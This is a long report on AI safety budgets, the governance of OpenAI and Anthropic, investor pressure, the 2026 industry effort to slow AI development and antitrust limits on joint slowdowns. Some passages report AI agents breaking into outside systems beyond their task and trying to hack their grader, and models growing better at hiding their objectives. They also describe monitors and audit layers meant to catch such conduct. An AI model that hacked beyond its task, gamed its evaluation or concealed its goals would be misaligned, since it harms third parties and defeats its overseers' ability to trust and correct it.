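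A developer could comply with the rule without slowing down. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on making its models more capable and nothing on safety. It can bring safety to one third of its total spending by moving about $3.3 billion out of capability research, which slows that research, or by raising another $5 billion for safety, which does not. A developer with eager investors will probably raise the money, while one that is short of cash has to move what it has, so the rule may restrain the weaker competitors most.

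None of the main laws on frontier AI, in California, New York and the European Union, sets a minimum safety budget. A legislature that wanted one would first have to define safety spending. It would also have to consider Gan's finding that developers race faster when they all devote a larger share of their resources to safety.

Figures on what developers spend on safety are scarce. One of the few recent ones is the 20 percent overhead for monitoring GPT-6 Astra, which isn't the share the whole company spends on safety. It still shows how much the definition of safety spending matters, because if monitoring counts, a developer could report a large share while doing little research on how to control future models.

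In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the company's spending commitments of roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years and its annualized revenue of $20 billion in 2025. The commitments average $175 billion a year, or about $20 million an hour. Most of that money pays for infrastructure that safety researchers can also use, so not all of it is meant to speed up development. The figures still help put the grants that outside researchers receive in perspective.

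### The industry's pooled fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023. That October they set up a fund for independent safety research, together with three foundations and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives its size as more than $10 million. OpenAI's spending commitments average about that much every half hour.

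The fund has paid out two rounds of grants. It began the first in April 2024, and in December 2025 it named 11 recipients that had received more than $5 million in total, an average of more than $450,000 each. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the fund chose them from over 100 proposals, or about one in ten.

Five of the recipients were universities or research nonprofits working on hacking, biological threats or the behavior of groups of AI agents: the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, the University of Toronto and SecureBio. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect when an AI agent is secretly working against its instructions. The others were FAR.AI, Faculty AI, FutureHouse, Nemesys Insights and the Institute for Decentralized AI.

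A company that has paid into such a fund can't take the money back when a rival overtakes it, but it can influence what happens to the money next. An independent body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over, so the developers' own association now manages money meant for research independent of them. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow, urgent projects and has announced no new contributions alongside that plan.

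### Foundations with AI shares

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that kept control of OpenAI when the company restructured in 2025, has far more to give. Its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of that year ($140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02 percent of that value.

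Almost none of the OpenAI Foundation's 2025 grant money went to safety research. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports grants of $40.5 million to 208 community organizations in December 2025, which was nearly all of the year's total.

The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience" (society's ability to cope with the technology). In March 2026 OpenAI said the Foundation would invest at least $1 billion over the following year in health, jobs, resilience and community programs. By December it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report based on a New York Times story. At that rate of approval, it would take nearly 17 years to reach $25 billion, even if every grant counted toward the pledge.

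Safety gets only part of this money. In June the Foundation announced more than $130 million in first grants for work on defenses against biological threats and cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026). Three months later, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for medical and biological datasets. The dataset grants may be an excellent use of charity, but they do not make frontier models safer.

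The Foundation also has close ties to OpenAI. Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* reports that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, left the company's research side in March to run the resilience program. He knows which problems need money, but he also spent more than a decade at the company whose models some of the grants should help to test.

Funding from other foundations increasingly depends on the same companies. Alexander Berger, chief executive of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this forecast assumes both Anthropic and OpenAI will go public. Independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how highly investors value them.

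Grants funded by AI shares are better protected from competitive pressure than an internal safety budget, because OpenAI's managers can't reassign a grant to a product team. But they are more exposed to a fall in AI share prices. A strict safety law or a long joint slowdown might cause such a fall, which would reduce funding for safety research just as demand for outside checks grew.

### Government grants

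Government money depends less on the industry's success, but there is little of it. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project, a grant program with £15 million. In February 2026 the British government said the program had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and that its first round would support 60 projects in eight countries. The program is roughly as large as a single $36 million grant that Coefficient Giving made to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems.

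Anthropic also supports the Alignment Project. Companies can contribute money to the program without choosing who receives it, which gives researchers more independence than a company's own grants do. But the companies still decide whether to contribute again, and a new government could close the program.

### Spending that looks like safety

Money for safety has less effect if a developer spends it on things it would have bought anyway. Suppose a company uses 4 percent of its computing power to study how to control future models, 6 percent to filter customers' requests and 10 percent to check its products for errors. It can announce a safety share of 20 percent without changing how it uses any of its computing power. Competition already rewards most of the filtering and error checking.

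OpenAI's cyberdefense program shows how hard it can be to separate safety spending from commercial spending. On September 3, 2026, the day it released GPT-6 Astra, the company committed $1 billion to helping essential services protect themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) lists AI tools, training and technical help among the program's offerings. A water company that repairs its software with a free model is safer, but it may also become a paying customer. OpenAI can also supply its own tools for less than it would charge for them. If half of the pledge were free use, valued at a list price two and a half times the running cost, that $500 million of use would cost OpenAI $200 million to provide.

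A pledge would be more useful if the developer defined in advance what counts as safety work and reported each kind separately. OpenAI already divides its chips among teams every quarter, so the records needed to check a computing pledge should exist. An embedded evaluator could compare those records with the pledge and publish a single percentage, which would reveal little to competitors.

### Safety research that speeds up AI

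Some research serves both safety and commercial purposes, even when nobody has relabeled it as safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer, began as a way to make AI follow human wishes. It also helped turn language models into products that people wanted to use.

The Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. A system that can design and carry out alignment experiments could probably do the same for experiments that make models more capable, so a larger safety budget could have sped up the race.

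Some safety work is less likely to speed up the race between developers. Tests for bioweapons knowledge, better security for model weights and studies of how people misuse AI do little to help a developer train a stronger model. A funder worried about the race can favor this work, but would then neglect the problem of controlling systems smarter than people, which motivated OpenAI's pledge.

### Why a budget doesn't delay a release

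Suppose both developers in the original two-developer table must spend 0.5 on safety research whether they are careful or fast. Every payoff falls by 0.5. Against a careful rival, Alpha now gets 2.5 by being careful and 3.5 by being fast. Against a fast rival, it gets −0.5 by being careful and 0.5 by being fast. Alpha still does better by 1 in both cases if it is fast, so the required spending gives it no reason to wait for the research results, even though they may reveal a danger.

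Committing computing power to safety can slow a developer if it comes out of the research share. In Gan's model, research speed is proportional to the square root of research computing power, so a developer that moves a fifth of its research chips to safety slows its research by about 11 percent. If it moves chips that serve customers instead, it keeps its research speed but loses revenue.

Still, the mechanisms that could delay a release need trained people and reliable tests, and someone has to pay for both beforehand. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in Redwood Research to help investigate. Redwood could do the work because Coefficient Giving was already funding it. Apollo Research and SecureBio, which received money from the industry's fund, now evaluate models for OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's unpaid reviews also depend on donors.

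Developers also pay to train new researchers. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) describes OpenAI's program and a similar one at Anthropic. Anthropic's program gives independent researchers money, mentoring and computing power, and usually leads to published work. Some of these researchers will later work for the companies that trained them, so the programs also help those companies recruit. But regulators and evaluators hire from the same small pool, and a law that requires outside tests will achieve little if too few people know how to run them.

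## Company structures, investors and the demand for growth

A company's safety budget lasts only as long as its leaders support it. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted unusual legal structures to stop investors from replacing those leaders or forcing them to put growth first.

| Device | Who can enforce it | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cap on investors' returns | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI dropped it in 2025 |
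| A nonprofit's control of OpenAI | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | The attorneys general accept new terms |
| Public benefit corporation (both companies) | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Shareholders vote to change the charter |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its trustees, who choose most directors | Founders and employees together can overrule it |
| Anthropic's founder share | The seven co-founders | It lapses when fewer than three have remained for 90 days |

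### OpenAI's nonprofit and its promises

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit without shareholders. In 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control so that it could raise money. It capped investors' returns, and the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap reduced what investors could gain if OpenAI beat all its competitors, but an investor whose stake had grown tenfold could still gain from another tenfold increase.

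OpenAI's 2018 charter went further, promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise would remove the reward for being first, because the two developers would be working together. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and the charter named nobody who could enforce the promise. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing, although AI was already doing part of the research at both.

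### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Sam Altman, and investors had no vote on the decision. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. If they had left, the board would have had nearly no staff, and the same people would have built the same models at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control.

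Reuters reported that the board also asked Dario Amodei to lead a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he declined. A merger would have ended one of the main rivalries in AI, much as the charter's promise was meant to do.

OpenAI's 2023 board crisis only partly tested whether a board can impose caution. A law firm's review later attributed Sam Altman's firing to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The directors explained little to the staff, who never had to weigh the value of their shares against a specific danger. Many employees of frontier developers have since publicly asked for a slower pace, so a board that stopped a dangerous model and published its reasons might now keep its staff.

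### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's need for money later changed the structure itself. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, but it could cut the amount to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. This is some of the clearest evidence of investors pushing against a safeguard, because OpenAI could lose up to $20 billion in investment by keeping its existing structure.

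OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the two attorneys general. In October its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation with no cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26 percent and Microsoft kept 27 percent, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

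The attorneys general set conditions for not opposing the change. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must also warn the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

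The rule on safety decisions is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh profit against the mission. A public official can also enforce the conditions without owning shares. But when the deal took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. If a delay lowered the value of the Foundation's $167 billion stake in OpenAI by 10 percent, the Foundation would lose about 400 times what it gave away in 2025.

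The conditions may also change. A scholar told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI $38 million, sued it in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission. In its defense, OpenAI published emails from when its founders were deciding how to pay for their research. In one from 2018, Musk told them that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough to compete with Google: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

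OpenAI chose which emails to publish, but they were written years before the lawsuit. The emails suggest that competition led the founders to seek outside investors, because they thought a nonprofit relying on donations could not keep up with a rival that funded AI from its profits.

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that he had known about the restructuring plans since 2021. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk vowed to appeal.

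The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so it is still unclear whether a court would hold a frontier developer to its founding purpose. The attorneys general remain the main enforcers.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from early on. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects.

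Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over that balance, and in a listed company they must hold 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A person harmed by one of Anthropic's models cannot sue on this ground. Courts also defer to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest. The law therefore protects cautious directors from shareholders but rarely forces directors to be cautious.

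The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to put suitable directors on Anthropic's board. Anthropic designed it as a "purpose trust", which trustees manage for a goal rather than for particular people, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). At first the trust could choose one of five directors. It can now choose four of seven, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thought the trustees looked like a good governance body, but not one specialized in AI safety.

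The trust has not always used this power. In early October, one of its four board seats had been empty since May (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with Dario Amodei, as chief executive, able to break a tie. The trust is also entitled to advance notice of certain decisions, such as handing over a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But the trustees do not manage the company day to day or set its strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). To stop a release, they would have to persuade the board or replace directors.

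Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic gave its co-founders a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The share pays nothing, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders would keep control even if they gave away 98 percent of their other shares. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the special share follows the public's votes. Amazon and Google, both investors in Anthropic, hold mostly non-voting stock.

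Anthropic's structure protects the founders from outside investors better than it protects the trust from the founders. In June, Fortune reported that a large majority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. Mowshowitz concluded that, under the structure Anthropic set out in October, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. At OpenAI in 2023, the chief executive and staff defeated the board without having any right to overrule it.

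### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and devoted about 94 of some 300 pages to risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picked out its warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that:

- Its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or the training of later models.
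- Its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure whether they are safe.
- The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

These warnings help protect Anthropic from lawsuits, since shareholders cannot easily claim that the company hid a danger it described. They are weaker evidence of what the company will do. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic presented most alignment problems as ordinary business risks and played down its willingness to pay for safety. By his reading, it will slow development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up AI development, the activity that triggers its strictest safety threshold.

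Anthropic has given up business over a principle at least once. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could drive away other customers. Still, refusing one customer's terms does not let a rival build a better model first, as a long pause in development might.

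Sharma (2026) proposed a harder test in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*: whether the people with authority to pause a release could still use it after the company missed a revenue target. Anthropic's structure has not faced that test, because its revenue was still growing fast when it went public.

### The offering and the share price

When trading began on November 19, there was little sign that Anthropic's public benefit status had led investors to pay less for its shares. The price rose 17 percent that day. The Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all. Some observers had expected a discount for a company that is not free to put investors first, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status could have this effect.

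Investors bought these shares even though Anthropic had warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. They can still put pressure on the company by selling, which can lower the share price. Each co-founder owned about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so a 10 percent fall would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of this stake, which weakens the personal incentive to keep the price up, but a lower price also makes it harder for the company to recruit staff with shares and to raise more money.

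The voting structure does not protect a developer from its computing suppliers, which can demand payment under their contracts whatever the trust or founders decide. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

Anthropic's share price since its offering gives a first hint of how public investors respond to caution. It fell below $83 within a week, according to Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026). On November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. By December 4 the shares were about 45 percent above the offering price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Investors evidently did not treat the pause as a disaster. They may have expected it to be short, or taken it as a sign that Anthropic's unreleased models were valuable, but a few days of volatile trading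 cannot separate these explanations from the effects of other news.

### OpenAI stays private

Altman announced in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He said it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Later that month he said OpenAI would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

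The safety reason is plausible. A listed company has to explain a canceled product to thousands of shareholders and report its results every quarter, and OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra that same month. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* pointed out that Anthropic was growing faster and that OpenAI, which was still burning cash, risked a lower valuation. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* cited unstable share prices. In June, before Altman gave the safety explanation, OpenAI said that some things it wanted to do were probably easier as a private company.

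Private investors expect growth too. In September OpenAI sought a valuation 64 percent higher than the $852 billion at which it had raised $122 billion in March. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank provided $110 billion of the March money, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing power or chips to AI developers, so if OpenAI expands, their stakes in it become more valuable and they sell more. An investor that is also a supplier therefore has an extra reason to oppose a slowdown in training. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) examines this kind of circular financing.

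While it stays private, OpenAI also does not have to publish a prospectus. Outsiders know about Anthropic's commitments, voting rights and admitted dangers largely because securities law required the company to disclose them.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and a group of prominent people signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

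The signers include Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel Prize in economics for work on contracts and corporate control, and the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig. Nate Soares, who wants to halt the development of superintelligence, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI progress. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's image is misleading without agreeing on what the company should do instead.

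In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its business depends on AI speeding up AI research, which supports the charge that it is racing. It also weakened its promise to pause, but the statement's claim that it did so "quietly" is harder to defend because the company published the new policy with its reasons. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally answers the charge of recklessness only if its presence at the frontier makes its rivals safer, which is difficult to demonstrate.

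### Google and Meta race too

If venture funding were the main cause of racing, companies that pay for AI from their own profits should be more patient. Fortune (2026) contrasted Alphabet, Google's parent, whose AI is part of older, profitable businesses, with OpenAI, which by January 2026 had raised about $64 billion, less than a twentieth of its reported spending commitments.

Google announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but at first let only small groups try it, and its leaders cited the risk to the company's reputation. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave Google a rival without changing its source of money, and within four months Google opened a chatbot based on LaMDA to the public.

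Founders with voting control can also choose speed, as Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta. He controls most of the votes, so shareholders cannot force him to race. In September 2025 he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that the greater risk was being too slow to reach superintelligence. Anthropic's founder share gives its co-founders similar freedom from shareholders, and how cautiously they use it depends on their goals and what they fear from rivals.

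Ownership by a profitable company can weaken other safeguards. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly so that no single company would control powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal.

These cases count against the claim that a developer races only if it depends on venture funding, but they don't show that such funding is harmless. Google hurried because of a product that OpenAI could not have built without outside investors, and OpenAI had sought those investors because of Google. With so few companies, nobody can separate the effect of funding from differences in leadership, products and timing. The contrast between the two groups is also fading, since by October 2026 Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for AI, according to a headline on KSL's *Who controls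 powerful AI?*.

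## The attempt to slow down together in 2026

A developer with patient owners still faces pressure from less patient rivals. In 2026, people at several frontier companies tried to get all of them to slow down together. The effort began in July with an employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,171 signers wanted the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. They included OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon.

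The signers asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown, and the statement committed no company to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. Such knowledge can change the outcome of a stag hunt, where each developer is careful only if it expects the other to be. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

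### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An Anthropic researcher had recently resigned, warning of the danger to humanity, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Amodei argued for slowing down. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

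Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face breach, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He noted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

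Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. Today's models can deceive people and act on their own, so researchers could use extra time to study real examples of this behavior. He believed that even one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China. The plan came with only one commitment, from Anthropic, to admit evaluators. Admitting evaluators doesn't slow a company down, though they can check whether it is keeping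 a promise to do so.

### Agreement within a day

Other company leaders responded within hours. Berkowitz reported that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Musk had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but he had stayed out of industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Ninety minutes after Musk's post, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

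Of the three, only Altman made a specific promise, which was to admit evaluators as Anthropic had. None of them named a speed or a date. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. OpenAI wanted the researcher to work on alignment, with people involved in the process, but it could also drive the acceleration that worried Amodei.

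President Trump rejected the idea of pacing. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), by September 14 he was calling the premise a "sick conspiracy", and he argued that a slowdown would give China an advantage. Grech observed on September 17 that neither Altman nor Musk had since defended the position they had endorsed. Their silence doesn't show that they had changed their minds, because opposing the president can be expensive for companies that depend on federal contracts and permits.

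### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump gathered the industry's leaders at the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Trump published the official text, one page plus a page of signatures, on his social network, Truth Social.

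The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). If a model in training breaks into another company's computers, for example, the developer's own monitoring should detect it. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works and that engineers have repaired the fault, and an outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

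The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord allows for the measures to become law later, but it is voluntary, has no penalty for violations, and does not limit the speed of AI development. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objected that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A developer could satisfy the outside-audit layer with either an embedded team or a brief review of its paperwork. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

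Companies that had done the least on safety have the most to change under the accord. Anthropic had already promised to admit evaluators, while the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The board committee could also improve oversight at OpenAI. Basu noted a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company. Months later, its models started breaking into other organizations' systems. A committee that hears directly from the auditors is harder for executives to bypass, provided its members are willing to challenge those executives.

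### What had changed by December

Amodei's plan had made some progress by early December, mostly on the parts that do not limit speed.

| Step | Who must act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company | Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted evaluators, on limited terms |
| Coordination among democracies | Companies and their governments | Six US companies have promised audits and meetings, but no common speed limit |
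| Global coordination | The United States, China and others | The White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China |

Developers kept introducing new models. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra in September but released its successor in November, and Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that month. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That estimate was for October, after the essay and the accord.

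Some work on joint standards followed. OpenAI had proposed common measurements, incident reports, and a way to make national and international standards compatible. By mid-October, the White House and some leading companies had released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation but thought it left other questions unanswered.

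The clearest attempts to slow research came from Anthropic alone. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei published a second essay, which also proposed principles for legislation. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time.

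Such a wait delays research by much less than 14 days, because the company can keep using its previous model. If the new model would make research 20 percent faster, the company does 14 days of work during the wait instead of 16.8. Once it starts using the new model, it can make up the difference in a little over two days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day offer inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour when the driver needed to stop. He now thought slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. If AI went through six more generations before reaching a critical level, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would total 84 days, even without subtracting the work done by older models.

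*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This is probably a bigger sacrifice, though the company can use the chips for other work during the delay. Parekh notes that Amodei proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic will do alone about a fifth of what it wants the law to require of everyone. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors did not punish it, at least that day.

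### Why antitrust law treats a slowdown with suspicion

Antitrust law exists to keep competitors from making deals at their customers' expense. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, mainly those that fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits such as better products. Executives who join a cartel can go to prison for up to 10 years, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

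Suppose Alpha and Beta agree in January that neither will release a new model before July. Customers lose six months of better models, and neither company has to fear that the other will overtake it. A court could treat the agreement as an illegal limit on output. If they instead adopt the same test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons, each can release its model as soon as the model passes, and they still compete on quality and price. A court would probably judge the shared test by the rule of reason.

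Shared standards can also be used to keep out competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep plastic pipe out of its model code, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to exempt them from antitrust law. AI developers could similarly design a safety test so that a new competitor fails.

American courts have also dealt with agreements to slow down a technology. In 1969, the government accused the largest US carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, using a joint research program as cover. The companies settled without admitting guilt. That delay was bad for people outside the industry, whereas a delay in AI might protect them. Still, the case shows why officials may distrust rivals who promise that slower progress will benefit the public.

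Developers who defended a joint slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would have a weak defense, even if their intentions were good. A professional society of engineers made a very similar argument when it banned its members from bidding against each other on price, claiming that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this in 1978 because antitrust law does not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful.

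White House support would not exempt developers from antitrust law. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that approval by government officials gives no immunity unless Congress has authorized it. The accord therefore gives developers a reason to meet but does not allow them to agree on release dates.

Developers can more safely slow down alone, as Anthropic did, or lobby together for a law that slows all of them. If Congress passes such a law, obeying it is not a conspiracy. The July statement fits the second approach, since it asked the government to act.

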